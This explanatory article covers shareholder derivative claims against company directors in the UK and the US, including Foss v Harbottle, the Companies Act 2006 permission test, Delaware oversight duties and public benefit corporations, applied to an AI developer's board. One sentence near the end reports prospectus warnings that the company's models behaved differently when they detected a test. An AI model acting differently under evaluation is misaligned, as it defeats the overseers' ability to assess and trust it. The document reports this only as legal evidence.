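# Derivative claims against company directors in the UK and Europe, and their use against an AI company's board

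## Who can sue a director, and why it is usually only the company

A derivative claim is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings, usually against the company's own directors, to enforce a right that belongs to the company. The shareholder has no claim of her own, so she derives one from the company, which has not sued. Any recovery goes to the company. Shareholders bring these claims often in the United States but seldom in the United Kingdom and continental Europe. In 2023 the English High Court refused to let the environmental group ClientEarth pursue one against Shell's directors over the company's climate strategy. Anyone who wanted to sue the board of a British AI company for ignoring a catastrophic risk would have to satisfy the same rules.

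A company is a legal person, separate from its shareholders and the people who run it. It can own land, sign contracts and go to court. Under section 170 of the *Companies Act 2006*, the main British company statute, directors owe their general duties to the company. Only the company can therefore enforce them, according to the government's Explanatory Notes to the Act.

Suppose a director's breach of duty costs a company £100 million, and an investor holds 1% of the shares. Her holding may now be worth £1 million less, but English courts will not generally let her sue for that loss because it only reflects the company's. The company should recover the £100 million, which should restore the value of her shares. If she brings a derivative claim and wins, the £100 million goes to the company, and she benefits only in proportion to her shareholding, like every other shareholder.

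A company's articles of association (the rulebook its shareholders adopt) normally let the board decide whether the company sues. When the complaint is about the board, the people making that decision are the people the company would be suing, or their close colleagues. They may refuse in order to protect themselves, but they may also have good reasons. A lawsuit costs money, takes up managers' time and can fail, so even a sound claim may not be worth bringing. It is hard for outsiders to tell why a board has refused.

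It is disputed whether the shareholders as a body can start a suit instead. In *Breckland Group Holdings v London & Suffolk Properties* (1989), a majority shareholder had begun a case in the company's name against its managing director. Mr Justice Harman stopped it because the company's articles gave the directors the power to run the business. Most academic writers disagree and think a simple majority vote of the shareholders is enough.

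### Foss v Harbottle

The leading case, from 1843, concerns a housing development. In September 1835 a group of investors set up the Victoria Park Company to buy 180 acres near Manchester, plant them as an ornamental park, and build houses there to sell or let. Parliament incorporated the company by a special Act in 1837. Two minority shareholders, Richard Foss and Edward Starkie Turton, later sued Thomas Harbottle and the other four directors, along with the company's solicitors and architect. They alleged that the directors had made land deals with themselves at the company's expense and had mortgaged its property in ways that its Act did not allow. They asked the court to make the defendants account to the company for the losses and to appoint a receiver to take charge of its property.

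The judge, Vice-Chancellor Wigram, dismissed the case without a trial because he agreed with the defendants that it must fail even if the alleged facts were true.

He started from the view that if the directors had done wrong, they had injured the whole corporation, and that a corporation and its members "are not the same thing for purposes like this". The corporation should therefore sue in its own name. Lawyers call this the proper claimant principle (in older cases, the proper plaintiff rule).

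Wigram then reasoned that a majority of shareholders at a general meeting could lawfully confirm the land deals, which would bind everyone, including Foss and Turton. If the court let the two dissenters sue, it might declare a deal void, and the shareholders could then approve it. Wigram would not let two individuals act in place of the general meeting while it could still act. This is the majority rule principle. A shareholder vote approving a director's breach of duty is called ratification, and it bars a claim over that breach.

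Wigram found the claim about the mortgages harder. A transaction beyond a company's legal powers is void, and a majority of members cannot confirm it if even one member objects. But Foss and Turton wanted the directors to pay personally for the consequences of the mortgages, not to have the court cancel them. The company had received the borrowed money and spent at least part of it on the land deals. Wigram did not think a company could adopt the deals, keep the benefit of the money, and still complain about how the directors had raised it. The members, again, were entitled to decide whether to adopt the deals.

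### The exception for fraud on the minority

Wigram also rejected the defendants' argument that individual members could never sue in this way. He thought "the claims of justice" should prevail over technical rules about who sues when no other adequate remedy remained. A court had already allowed shareholders to sue for the return of their company's money in *Hichens v. Congreve*, a case from the 1820s about the Arigna mines in Ireland. Sir William Congreve and two associates had bought the mines for £10,000 and arranged to sell them for £25,000 to a company they were forming, with Congreve as its chairman.

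Judges developed the exception known as fraud on the minority from such cases. "Fraud" here extends beyond lying to abuses of power by which directors or majority shareholders gain at the company's expense. The claimant also had to show that the wrongdoers controlled the company and so could block any independent decision to sue, which is why the law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide *Derivative claims demystified* traces the old derivative claim to the abuse of control. This requirement follows from Wigram's reasoning that the decision belongs to an honest majority if one can still meet and vote. According to the article *The rule in Foss v Harbottle is dead*, a shareholder could bring a derivative claim at common law only when the general meeting could not act in the company's interest.

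Lord Justice Jenkins gave the classic restatement of these rules in *Edwards v Halliwell* (1950), in which members of a vehicle builders' union successfully challenged a fee increase that the union had imposed without the ballot and two-thirds majority its rules required. Besides the exception for fraud on the minority, he recognised that a simple majority cannot stop a member from suing over an act beyond the organisation's powers, a decision made without a required special majority, or an invasion of the member's personal rights.

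The fraud on the minority exception worked tolerably well in a small firm where, for example, two brothers on the board held 70% of the votes. It was of little use in a large listed company, where directors rarely hold close to a majority, and it did not usually cover directors who had been careless but had gained nothing. A claimant could also spend a great deal of time and money just establishing that she was entitled to sue. In *Prudential Assurance v. Newman Industries* (1982), the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge should have settled that question before hearing the derivative action. The court also doubted whether "the justice of the case" was a practical test for making exceptions to the rule.

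Parliament replaced this exception with a statutory claim in 2006. *Mapping Types of Shareholder Lawsuits Across Jurisdictions* (Gelter, 2017) explains that the claim must arise from a director's "negligence, default, breach of duty or breach of trust", and that it can concern a proposed act as well as a past one. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, a shareholder can now sue over carelessness that brought the director no personal benefit, and need not show that the wrongdoers control the company. She does need the court's permission to continue the claim. The company remains the proper claimant, and the derivative claim remains an exception.

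### The duties a claimant would rely on

A shareholder who reaches court must still identify a duty that the directors broke. The Act contains seven general duties, three of which matter most for a complaint about long-term risk.

Under section 171, a director must follow the company's constitution, which includes the articles and certain decisions of the members. The director must also use each power only for the purpose for which the company granted it. For example, a board with the power to issue new shares to raise money may not use it simply to shrink a troublesome shareholder's stake.

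Section 172 is the duty to promote the success of the company. A director must take the course that "he considers, in good faith" to have the best chance of bringing that success about. Success here means success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", and "members" in British company law generally means shareholders. In reaching a decision the director must have regard, among other matters, to:

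- (a) what the decision is likely to lead to in the long term;
- (b) the interests of employees;
- (c) relationships with suppliers, customers and others;
- (d) the effect of the company's operations on the community and the environment;
- (e) the value of a reputation for high standards of business conduct;
- (f) fairness between the members.

The words "he considers" leave the choice to the director, so a judge does not ask which strategy would have been best, although separate case law addresses how far honest belief protects a director. The list also has limited force, because directors must take the community and the environment into account as part of pursuing the members' benefit. The government called this approach "enlightened shareholder value" in its notes on section 172. A town that a company has polluted cannot sue under section 172, because the directors owe this duty to the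 company.

If a company has a purpose other than its members' benefit, such as an altruistic aim, section 172(2) requires its directors to pursue that purpose instead. The law also requires directors to consider creditors in some circumstances, chiefly when insolvency threatens.

Section 174 requires a director to exercise "reasonable care, skill and diligence". The court compares the director with a reasonably diligent person who has the knowledge, skill and experience that anyone doing the same job ought to have, plus any more that the director actually has. So a finance director cannot use inexperience as a defence, and a board member who used to be a machine-learning researcher is judged as someone with that expertise. Courts once expected only as much skill as a person with the director's own knowledge and experience could offer. The government's *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*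 trace the stricter standard to section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986.

A director must comply with every duty that applies. A director who breaks the company's constitution breaches section 171, even if they sincerely believe that doing so would make the company more successful. Shareholders can write stricter duties into the articles, but they can weaken the statutory duties only where the Act permits. A director who breaches a duty may have to compensate the company, return its property or hand over profits.

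### Enforcement without a derivative claim

A derivative claim is private enforcement, because a shareholder brings it and no public body need be involved. Before 2006, derivative claims were rarely how directors were made to pay. In most successful cases against directors, a new board had taken over and sued its predecessors, or the company had become insolvent and a liquidator had sued. A liquidator collects an insolvent company's assets for its creditors, and those assets include any claim against former directors.

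Public authorities aim instead to protect the public from the director in future. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court can ban a person from running companies, though a ban does not by itself repay the company. In *Part 8 Directors, their duties and powers*, a manual for officials who handle insolvencies, the Insolvency Service advises that a breach of duty that lets them recover assets may also count as misconduct under the Act.

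Shareholders also have some claims of their own. Gelter notes that individual shareholders in the UK can enforce the proper-purpose rule in section 171, because the courts treat it as part of their personal rights under the company's constitution. A shareholder may also bring an unfair prejudice petition, a personal claim that those in charge have run the company in a way that unfairly harms its members. It mostly helps people who cannot easily sell their shares in small private companies.

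Few routes to a claim remain when a company is solvent and its directors are taking a risk that has not yet gone wrong. There is no liquidator, and the sitting board is unlikely to sue itself. If most shareholders are content, a dissenting minority has to rely on a derivative claim or any personal rights it has.

### Too few suits or too many

People have long disagreed about how easy it should be to bring a derivative claim. In *Empirical analysis of the statutory derivative claim*, Gibbs and Ogbonnaya set out the case for allowing such suits, which is that other checks on directors have gaps. Shareholders can vote directors out, a rival can take over a badly run company, and regulators can step in, but scholars doubt that any of these works well enough alone. If nobody outside the boardroom could ever sue, a director with enough to gain from misconduct could act with impunity. Even an occasional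 suit may deter misconduct by other directors.

The case against shareholder suits is mostly about incentives. Shareholders want directors to take sensible risks, but directors who may have to pay personally when a risk turns out badly will choose safer projects or ask for higher pay. Directors also usually understand the business better than the people second-guessing them. And a shareholder who sues can ignore the effect on other investors, so she may use the suit to extract something for herself. Gibbs and Ogbonnaya note that when American companies began using special committees to weed out frivolous suits, the number of suits rose, because settling with the claimants' lawyers cost less than setting up a committee.

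The worry that lawsuits make boards too cautious is weak when a director has taken company money for himself, because directors should be deterred from doing that. It is much stronger when the claim is that a board misjudged an uncertain business risk. Climate change claims are of this second kind, and most AI claims would be too.

Parliament heard both sides of the argument when it debated the 2006 reform. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had asked for "more modern, flexible and accessible criteria". *Derivative claims under UK company law* (Wooldridge and Davies, 2012) reports that members of the House of Lords feared a great increase in claims. In the Commons, the Conservative MP Jonathan Djanogly wanted the statute to require fraud on the minority and wrongdoer control. He warned that without the old case law, nobody would know for some time how far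 the new claim reached, and companies would bear most of the burden of finding out. Parliament left out both requirements and relied on judges to stop unsuitable claims by refusing permission.

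## The United States, where shareholders often sue

A shareholder in an American company can bring a derivative claim without a judge's permission. Her main obstacle is the board, which keeps control of the claim unless she shows that at least half of its members cannot judge it fairly. Company law in the United States is state law, and large companies commonly incorporate in Delaware, where the Court of Chancery hears company disputes without a jury.

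### A Delaware suit, step by step

Under section 327 of Delaware's company statute, a stockholder who files a derivative claim must have held her shares at the time of the alleged wrong, or have received them by operation of law from someone who did. The courts also expect her to keep them until the case ends. Section 327 sets no minimum holding, according to the legal teaching collection Open Casebook, so a person with one share can sue the board of a trillion-dollar company.

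A well-advised claimant inspects the company's records before suing. Section 220 lets a stockholder do this for a proper purpose, which includes investigating wrongdoing if she has a credible basis for suspecting it. She needs the records early because her complaint must contain detailed facts, and she has no right to the wider disclosure available in a lawsuit until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

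The complaint must also explain either what the claimant did to persuade the directors to sue, a step Delaware lawyers call demand, or why asking them would have been futile. The reasoning is close to that of *Foss v Harbottle*, since the claim belongs to the company and the board runs the company. If she asks and the directors refuse, a court will treat the refusal like any other business decision and will seldom disturb it. By asking, she also concedes that they were fit to decide. Most claimants therefore argue futility instead of asking.

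The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test for futility in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). The judge assesses each director separately. A director cannot fairly consider a demand if he gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, if he faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or if he lacks independence from someone in either position. If that is true of at least half the board, the court excuses demand and the stockholder may go ahead with the claim.

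In that case a pension fund complained that Facebook's directors had approved a new class of shares to suit Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook had dropped the plan, but it had spent more than $20 million defending an earlier lawsuit and paid $68.7 million to the lawyers on the other side. The fund lost. Delaware lets a company put a clause in its charter that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness, and Facebook had one. Its directors therefore did not face a substantial likelihood of liability for carelessness, so the fund could not use that claim to show that asking the board to sue was futile. In practice, a claimant suing the directors of a company with such a clause has to allege disloyalty or bad faith.

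Even when the court excuses demand, the company can appoint a special litigation committee of independent directors to investigate the claim and ask the court to dismiss it. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the court examines the committee's independence, good faith and the quality of its investigation, and may then decide for itself whether the suit should continue.

Cases that get past these points mostly settle. A judge has to approve the terms after the other stockholders have had notice, because the claimant is bargaining over a right that belongs to the company. The directors' insurers often pay the settlement, and the judge awards the claimant's lawyer a fee, usually out of that money. The lawyer has typically worked unpaid until then, and a claimant who loses does not normally owe the other side's legal fees.

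### How many suits there are

In *Private Enforcement of Corporate Law* (2009), Armour, Black and colleagues made what they believed was the first quantitative comparison of such suits in the UK and the United States. They searched UK court filings from 2004 to 2006 for claims that directors of publicly traded companies had breached their duties. They found almost none, and put a director's chance of facing such a suit at "virtually nil". Directors of British companies that operated in America may even have been more likely to face a claim under UK company law in an American court than in a British one, though such claims were unlikely to succeed.

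For the United States, the team counted court decisions from 2000 to 2007. Suits were more common than in Britain, but only a small percentage of public companies faced one serious enough to produce a reported opinion, and courts dismissed a substantial fraction of those. The count misses cases that settled without an opinion, so the American and British figures measure slightly different things. That difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because the British search covered filings and so should have caught even weak cases.

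Armour and colleagues also concluded that private suits against directors are less central to a strong stock market than theory suggested. From 1998 to 2007 the British stock market was worth on average 1.52 times national output, against 1.43 times in the United States, and both countries had many companies with no dominant shareholder. The study found some substitutes for these suits in Britain, above all takeover regulation, which screens deals in advance. These findings are reassuring about investors' confidence in the market, but less so about a danger that no regulator screens.

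These figures predate most of the experience with Britain's 2006 reform. A decade later, Gindis and Gibbs (2019) found in *De Jure Convergence, De Facto Divergence* that practice still differed sharply. They argue that British courts demand more evidence than shareholders are likely to have, and that the risk of paying the other side's legal costs if they lose also deters shareholders from suing.

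### The duty of oversight

A stockholder who cannot point to self-dealing will often allege that the directors failed to watch over the company. The modern form of this claim comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark was a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this, and the parties settled, mainly for promises of better supervision. Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement because he thought the claims were weak. He wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to the board, and that only a sustained or systematic failure to make that effort would make them liable. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

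The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they set up no reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job. Delaware treats that as bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty, so the charter clause excusing carelessness does not protect them.

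Courts went on dismissing most of these claims. One exception was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed its plants and had to take new investment that diluted existing stockholders' shares. One stockholder inspected the board's records and found very little about food safety. According to his complaint, no board committee was responsible for it, the directors set aside no regular time to discuss it, and managers had no procedure for reporting on it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes did not show that anyone had told the board.

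Blue Bell replied that it followed the food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the directors on operations. The Supreme Court did not think this was enough. Because Blue Bell made one product and food safety was "mission critical", the directors had to make some effort of their own to monitor it. The case later settled for $60 million.

Boeing stockholders sued the company's directors after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the claim to proceed. The stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and relied on managers to raise it when they chose. They also alleged that the directors had ignored a clear warning by treating the first crash largely as a publicity problem and not looking into the aircraft's safety themselves.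 The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Zurn and the Supreme Court were both ruling on motions to dismiss, so they assumed the alleged facts were true. Neither case went to trial, where those facts would have been tested.

### Why a bad gamble is different

An oversight claim concerns whether directors tried to inform themselves and whether they responded to signs of trouble, usually signs that the company was breaking the law. It does not ordinarily cover whether a risk was wise. Citigroup stockholders tried to extend it that far after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, arguing that the directors had ignored public warnings about the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim in 2009 because the warnings were evidence of a worsening market, not of unlawful conduct at the bank. Judging whether the directors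 had taken too much risk would have meant second-guessing a business decision, which Delaware judges refuse to do when directors were informed, had no personal stake and acted in good faith.

The SolarWinds case is closer to the problems of a technology company. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the firm's software, which then reached up to 18,000 customers. Stockholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack, although the firm's business depended on it. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the claim in 2022 because he thought the board's supervision was poor but not in bad faith. Board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, even if they reported on it poorly, and the harm came from the hackers' crimes rather than from the company breaking a law.

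These decisions apply awkwardly to an AI company. A board with no means of hearing about dangerous results from the company's own safety tests would look something like Blue Bell's. A board that received full reports, understood that the danger was grave, and lawfully chose to continue would look much more like Citigroup's, and would probably be safe from an oversight claim. The claim becomes stronger if legislators make a safety precaution a legal requirement, because ignoring it is then a question of legal compliance.

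### Narrower access since 2025

Delaware amended its company statute in March 2025, after some well-known companies had left the state or threatened to. One change created safe harbours for transactions in which a director or controlling stockholder has a conflict of interest. If independent directors or disinterested stockholders approve the deal in the prescribed way, a court can no longer set it aside or award damages because of the conflict. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* notes that the Delaware Supreme Court has since upheld the safe-harbour statute.

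The change to section 220 matters more for claims about risk. A stockholder must now describe her purpose and the records she wants with reasonable particularity. The statute lists the records she can normally get, chiefly the charter and bylaws, board and committee minutes, papers that went to the board, and recent financial statements. She generally cannot get emails unless the company lacks the formal records or she meets a demanding standard of proof. A stockholder could still start a case like Blue Bell's, which rested on what was missing from the minutes, but she would find it harder to show before filing that managers knew of a danger and kept it from the directors.

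Texas went further in May 2025. Its new law lets a listed company use its bylaws or certificate of formation to set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, that a shareholder must own to bring a derivative claim. An unlisted company with at least 500 shareholders can do the same if it opts in to a related part of the law. Tesla adopted the full 3% within days, when a stake of that size was worth roughly $30 billion. The option is also relevant to AI because SpaceX, which moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI by the time it filed a prospectus in June 2026, according to the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*.

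### Suing a public benefit corporation

Delaware has its own ownership threshold for suits to enforce the balancing duty of directors of public benefit corporations. These directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty under section 365(a) of the Delaware Code, and section 367 requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. They must also comply with section 327 and the court's usual rules, including the demand rule.

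Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is a company of this kind. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that it is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for a Nasdaq listing on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, a claimant needs 24,097 shares to reach $2 million. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so listing lowered the threshold from about $30 billion, which is 2% of that valuation, to $2 million. A pension fund could easily meet it, and so could 200 people with $10,000 of stock each.

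Winning would be much harder, because directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The Court of Chancery applied this statutory protection in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, after two large lenders had taken control of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation. Wachtell Lipton (2026) explains that an ordinary board selling control might have to get the best price for stockholders, but MPower's directors did not, and they had to weigh the other interests too. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the court dismissed the complaint because the stockholders had not overcome the directors' protection.

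Those stockholders wanted the board to give more weight to their financial interests. Someone who accused Anthropic's board of putting revenue ahead of safety would be making the opposite complaint, but under the same lenient standard. The company's public purpose is also hard to measure. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company had wide leeway in deciding whether it was benefiting society. Damages are unlikely too, because unless the charter provides otherwise, Delaware law does not count a failure to balance these interests as bad faith or disloyalty, and the clause that excuses directors from paying damages would still cover it. A claimant would more realistically ask the court to block a decision.

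A stockholder could instead bring an ordinary oversight claim, to which section 367, by its wording, does not apply. Gadinis points to warnings in Anthropic's prospectus that the company's monitoring does not cover every deployment and that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test. A claimant could cite these as signs of trouble, though they also suggest that the company has some system for finding problems. The claimant would still have to address the demand requirement. A trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic generally has the power to elect a majority of the directors. It may be hard to show that directors chosen this way cannot judge a claim against the company's founders.

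## The UK permission test under the Companies Act 2006

An English shareholder can file a derivative claim without permission, but needs a judge's permission to continue it. Sections 260 to 264 of the Companies Act 2006 set the rules for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland's rules are very similar, except that a shareholder needs the court's permission before starting a claim. The High Court judge Lewison (2009) gave the best-known explanation of sections 260 to 264 in *Iesini & Ors v Westrip Holdings Ltd & Ors*, a dispute over mining rights in Greenland.

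### Who can sue, and over what

Only a member of the company can bring the claim. Under section 112, a member is normally someone whose name is on the company's register of members. There is no minimum shareholding, and the member need not have joined before the wrong occurred. A person can therefore buy a single share in order to sue over something that happened years earlier, which Delaware law does not allow.

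Many investors in listed companies are not members in this sense. Someone who buys shares through an online broker usually holds them through a nominee, a company that has legal title to the shares of thousands of customers and appears on the register as the member. The investor still gets the dividends and bears the losses. In *Enviroco v Farstad* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a parent company was no longer a member of another company after putting its shares into the name of a bank's nominee as security for a loan. The case was about the definition of a subsidiary, but it relied on the same idea of membership.

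An investor in this position could ask the nominee to sue, but a nominee has little reason to take on the cost and risk for one customer. Moving at least one share into her own name before filing is simpler. Holders of American depositary receipts in a British company have the same problem, because the registered shareholder is usually a bank or its nominee.

Section 260 covers only claims that arise from a director's wrong. Directors include former directors and shadow directors, who are people whose instructions the board usually follows. The claimant can also sue an outsider if that claim arises from the director's wrong. Lewison's examples were someone who dishonestly helps a director breach a duty and someone who knowingly receives company property as a result of the breach.

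If a supplier cheats the company and the directors drop the matter for reasons of their own, a shareholder cannot bring a derivative claim against the supplier, because the directors did not cause the original wrong. She can only seek permission to sue the directors for failing to act. The Law Commission accepted this result in its 1997 report on shareholder remedies because it thought that letting shareholders decide whether to sue third parties would encourage too much interference in management, especially as it was also proposing to allow claims over directors' negligence.

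A board might start a half-hearted case to block a serious one, so section 262 lets a member apply to take over a claim that the company is not pursuing diligently. Section 264 lets one member apply to replace another whose derivative claim has stalled, which is useful if the directors have paid the first claimant to drop it.

### The decision on the papers

A judge first reads the claimant's evidence, without requiring any from the company or the directors. The claimant has to show a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if the other side gave no answer. According to Lewison, the claimant must show this both for the company's right to sue and for the director's wrong that gives rise to it. If the claimant fails, the judge must dismiss the application, but the claimant can ask for a hearing to reconsider the decision. ClientEarth's claim against Shell ended at this stage.

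The paper stage is meant to spare the company the expense of answering a hopeless application, but it seems to have stopped very few of the early claims. All 21 of the statutory claims that Gibbs and Ogbonnaya studied passed it, while only 56% of their older cases met the equivalent requirement. Some of that difference may arise because they used reported judgments, and a judge who refuses an application on paper may never produce one.

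### The full hearing

If the claim passes the first stage, the company and the directors can give evidence and argue against it. Under section 263(2), the judge must refuse permission if the company authorised the director's conduct in advance or has since ratified it, or if a person acting in accordance with section 172 (the duty to promote the company's success) would not seek to continue the claim.

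Judges read the section 172 bar on permission narrowly, because sensible directors often disagree about whether to sue. Lewison J held that the bar applies only when no director acting in accordance with section 172 would continue the claim. If some would and others would not, the judge can decide whether to give permission.

When shareholders vote on ratification, section 239 excludes the votes of the director concerned and anyone connected with him. This protects the minority in a company that the wrongdoer controls. It gives less protection to a dissenting shareholder in a large listed company, where institutions with no connection to the board hold most of the votes. A simple majority vote can end the claim if the law allows shareholders to ratify the breach.

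If none of these bars applies, the judge has a discretion. Section 263(3) requires the judge to consider, in particular:

- whether the claimant is acting in good faith in seeking to continue the claim;
- how much importance a person following section 172 would attach to continuing it;
- whether the company could authorise or ratify the conduct, and would be likely to;
- whether the company has decided not to pursue the claim;
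- whether the claimant could sue over the same conduct in her own right.

The Act does not specify how much weight to give each of these factors, and the judge can consider others too. A claimant who has another remedy can still get permission. Lewison pointed out that if Parliament had wanted another remedy to rule out permission, it would have made it an absolute bar.

Under section 263(4) the judge must also have particular regard to the views of members who have no personal interest in the matter. Lewison found this hard to interpret, since every shareholder stands to gain or lose when the company sues. He thought the phrase probably meant members who had no part in the alleged wrong and would benefit from the claim only through their shares. On that reading, most pension funds and asset managers in a listed company would qualify, and their opposition could greatly weaken a claimant's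 application for permission.

### Iesini v Westrip

Dimitri Iesini and three other shareholders of Westrip, an English company, sued over the loss of a licence to explore for rare metals in Greenland. A 2007 valuation had put the licence at $900 million. Westrip existed to fund the project, but the licence belonged to Rimbal, an Australian company owned by the geologist Gregory Barnes. In February 2007 Westrip agreed to buy Rimbal from Barnes and his associate Janine Walker in exchange for a special class of Westrip shares.

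Westrip never validly issued those shares. In June 2008 its shareholders voted out most of the board, including Iesini, and Barnes became a director again, joining Walker, who was already on the board. That autumn the new board took advice from English barristers and Australian solicitors, who thought that Barnes and Walker, as the sellers, were entitled to cancel the sale. They cancelled it, and the board gave Rimbal back to them. Rimbal then claimed Westrip's stake in a joint venture based on a second Greenland licence, and the board was preparing to settle that claim as well.

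The shareholders filed their derivative claim in June 2009, and a judge let it past the paper stage two weeks later. The full permission hearing involved about four days of argument and seven lever arch files of exhibits. Lewison agreed with an earlier judge that a permission hearing should not turn into a mini-trial, but held that the claimant needs more than a prima facie case at this stage and that the judge must form a provisional view of the claim's strength. Doing that cheaply is difficult when the facts are complicated.

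Lewison then said that a director deciding whether to sue would consider the value and strength of the claim, what it would cost to bring and whether the company could afford it. The director would also consider whether the defendants could pay if they lost, what the company would owe if it lost, including the other side's costs, and any disruption to the business or other damage, such as losing a valuable employee or alienating a key customer. Lewison thought weighing these factors was a matter of business judgment, for which judges were "ill-equipped" unless the answer was clear. His list, which he did not present as complete, does not include harm to people outside the company.

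The judge thought the complaint about giving Rimbal back was a clear case for refusing permission. The board had asked specialists about a technical legal question and followed their advice, so no director acting properly would continue the claim. He also would not have let Iesini and his brother pursue this complaint, because they had sat on the board that failed to issue the shares. Another claim, for money Westrip had spent on developing Rimbal's licence, did not allege any wrong by a director and so fell outside section 260. An allegation of conspiracy added little to the rest. He refused permission for all of these claims.

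Rimbal held the second licence in name, but there were signed documents acknowledging that it did so on trust for Westrip, and Lewison thought Westrip's claim to own it was strong. Australian barristers had advised otherwise, after taking instructions partly from Barnes and Walker, who would gain if there was no trust. However, Westrip's ownership did not depend on any wrong by its directors, so a derivative claim was not the way to establish it. The board had also agreed to reconsider whether to settle, and Lewison adjourned this part of the application to let it do so. Otherwise he would have refused permission here too, because Westrip might have to pay the claimants' costs and because the claimants could bring an unfair prejudice petition instead.

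Iesini therefore had one good point but still did not get permission to sue over it. The case also suggests that it will be hard to bring a derivative claim against directors who take and follow competent outside advice.

### What a successful claim looks like

In *Stainer v Lee & Ors*, Roth (2010) gave Robin Stainer permission to continue a derivative claim after a one-day hearing. Stainer held 0.08% of the private company, and the other side held 87%. The claim, for about £7 million, concerned an interest-free loan of the company's money. Gerard Lee, the main defendant, said an earlier offer document had provided for interest-free lending, but Gibbs and Ogbonnaya report that it had not. There was a clear conflict of interest. Independent shareholders had approved the loan, but according to the blog Gibbs Law and Life, they did so because of a deception, so their vote did not help the defendants.

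Roth thought it could be in a company's interests to continue a weaker claim than this if the possible recovery was very large, or a small claim if it was very likely to succeed.

In *Kiani v Cooper*, from the same year, the claimant and the defendant each owned half of the company, and about £296,000 was at stake. The defendant had six weeks to produce evidence in his favour but produced none. The judge gave permission, but only up to the stage at which the parties disclose their documents. In both cases someone had apparently used the company's money for his own benefit, and the judge could see the problem without assessing any business strategy.

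### How claims have fared

*Assessing and rethinking the statutory scheme for derivative actions* (Keay, 2016) found only 22 applications for permission across the UK between October 2007 and September 2015, fewer than three a year, of which courts granted eight. A tally on Gibbs Law and Life of 20 claims in England and Wales up to November 2016 also lists eight permissions, and 12 refusals, one of which was really an adjournment.

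Gibbs and Ogbonnaya compared all 21 claims reported under the statute in England and Wales up to May 2017 with a sample of 27 under the older law. Judges allowed nine of the 21 (43%) and 11 of the 27 (41%), a difference easily explained by chance. Excluding claims that failed at a basic hurdle, they allowed nine of 14 under the statute and 11 of 21 under the older law, a difference that could also be due to chance. The average hearing shortened from 3.2 days to 1.8, excluding two very long older cases. Gibbs and Ogbonnaya concluded that the statute had not made derivative claims more accessible.

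With so few cases, only a very large improvement in the success rate would have shown up clearly. The rate also depends on who decides to sue. If the reform had encouraged weaker claims, the rate could have stayed the same even though judges had become more generous. But the number of claims would then probably have risen a lot, and it did not.

In *Derivative Claims Metadata* (2018), Gibbs and Ogbonnaya also looked at what successful claims had in common. In all 20 of them, old and new, the judge had found no reason to dismiss the claim, so every claim with even one point against it was refused. Under the statute, nobody got permission unless the judge thought that a director following section 172 would attach weight to the claim. These patterns are weaker evidence than they seem, because Gibbs and Ogbonnaya scored each factor from the judge's own reasons, and a judge who has decided to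 grant permission will naturally explain why the objections fail.

All nine successful statutory claims were among the 16 that alleged what the researchers classed as a fiduciary breach, meaning a breach of sections 175 to 177, which deal with conflicts of interest and similar disloyalty. Only one claim was for negligence alone, and none rested solely on sections 171 to 173, which include the duty to promote the company's success.

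All nine successes also involved private companies, and in six of them the two sides held equal shares. Two of the 21 claims concerned public companies, and both failed. (A public company may offer shares to the public but is not necessarily listed.) One was *Bridge v Daley* (2015), the negligence claim, in which a shareholder in a publicly traded company also alleged market manipulation. He had trouble finding evidence for this, and the judge did not accept that a fall in the share price showed a loss to the company. None of the independent shareholders whose views were before the court supported him. By 2017, there was no example of a court letting a shareholder sue a listed company's board under the Act for misjudging a risk.

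### Whether the filter is too strict

The Law Commission wanted to make shareholder remedies "more affordable and more appropriate in modern conditions". Keay argues that the statute has failed to do this, and that judges are about as suspicious of derivative claims as they were before. He compares the UK's 36% success rate with 61% in an Australian study and 70% in one from New Zealand. The comparison gives his argument some support, but he accepts that the British applications may have been weak.

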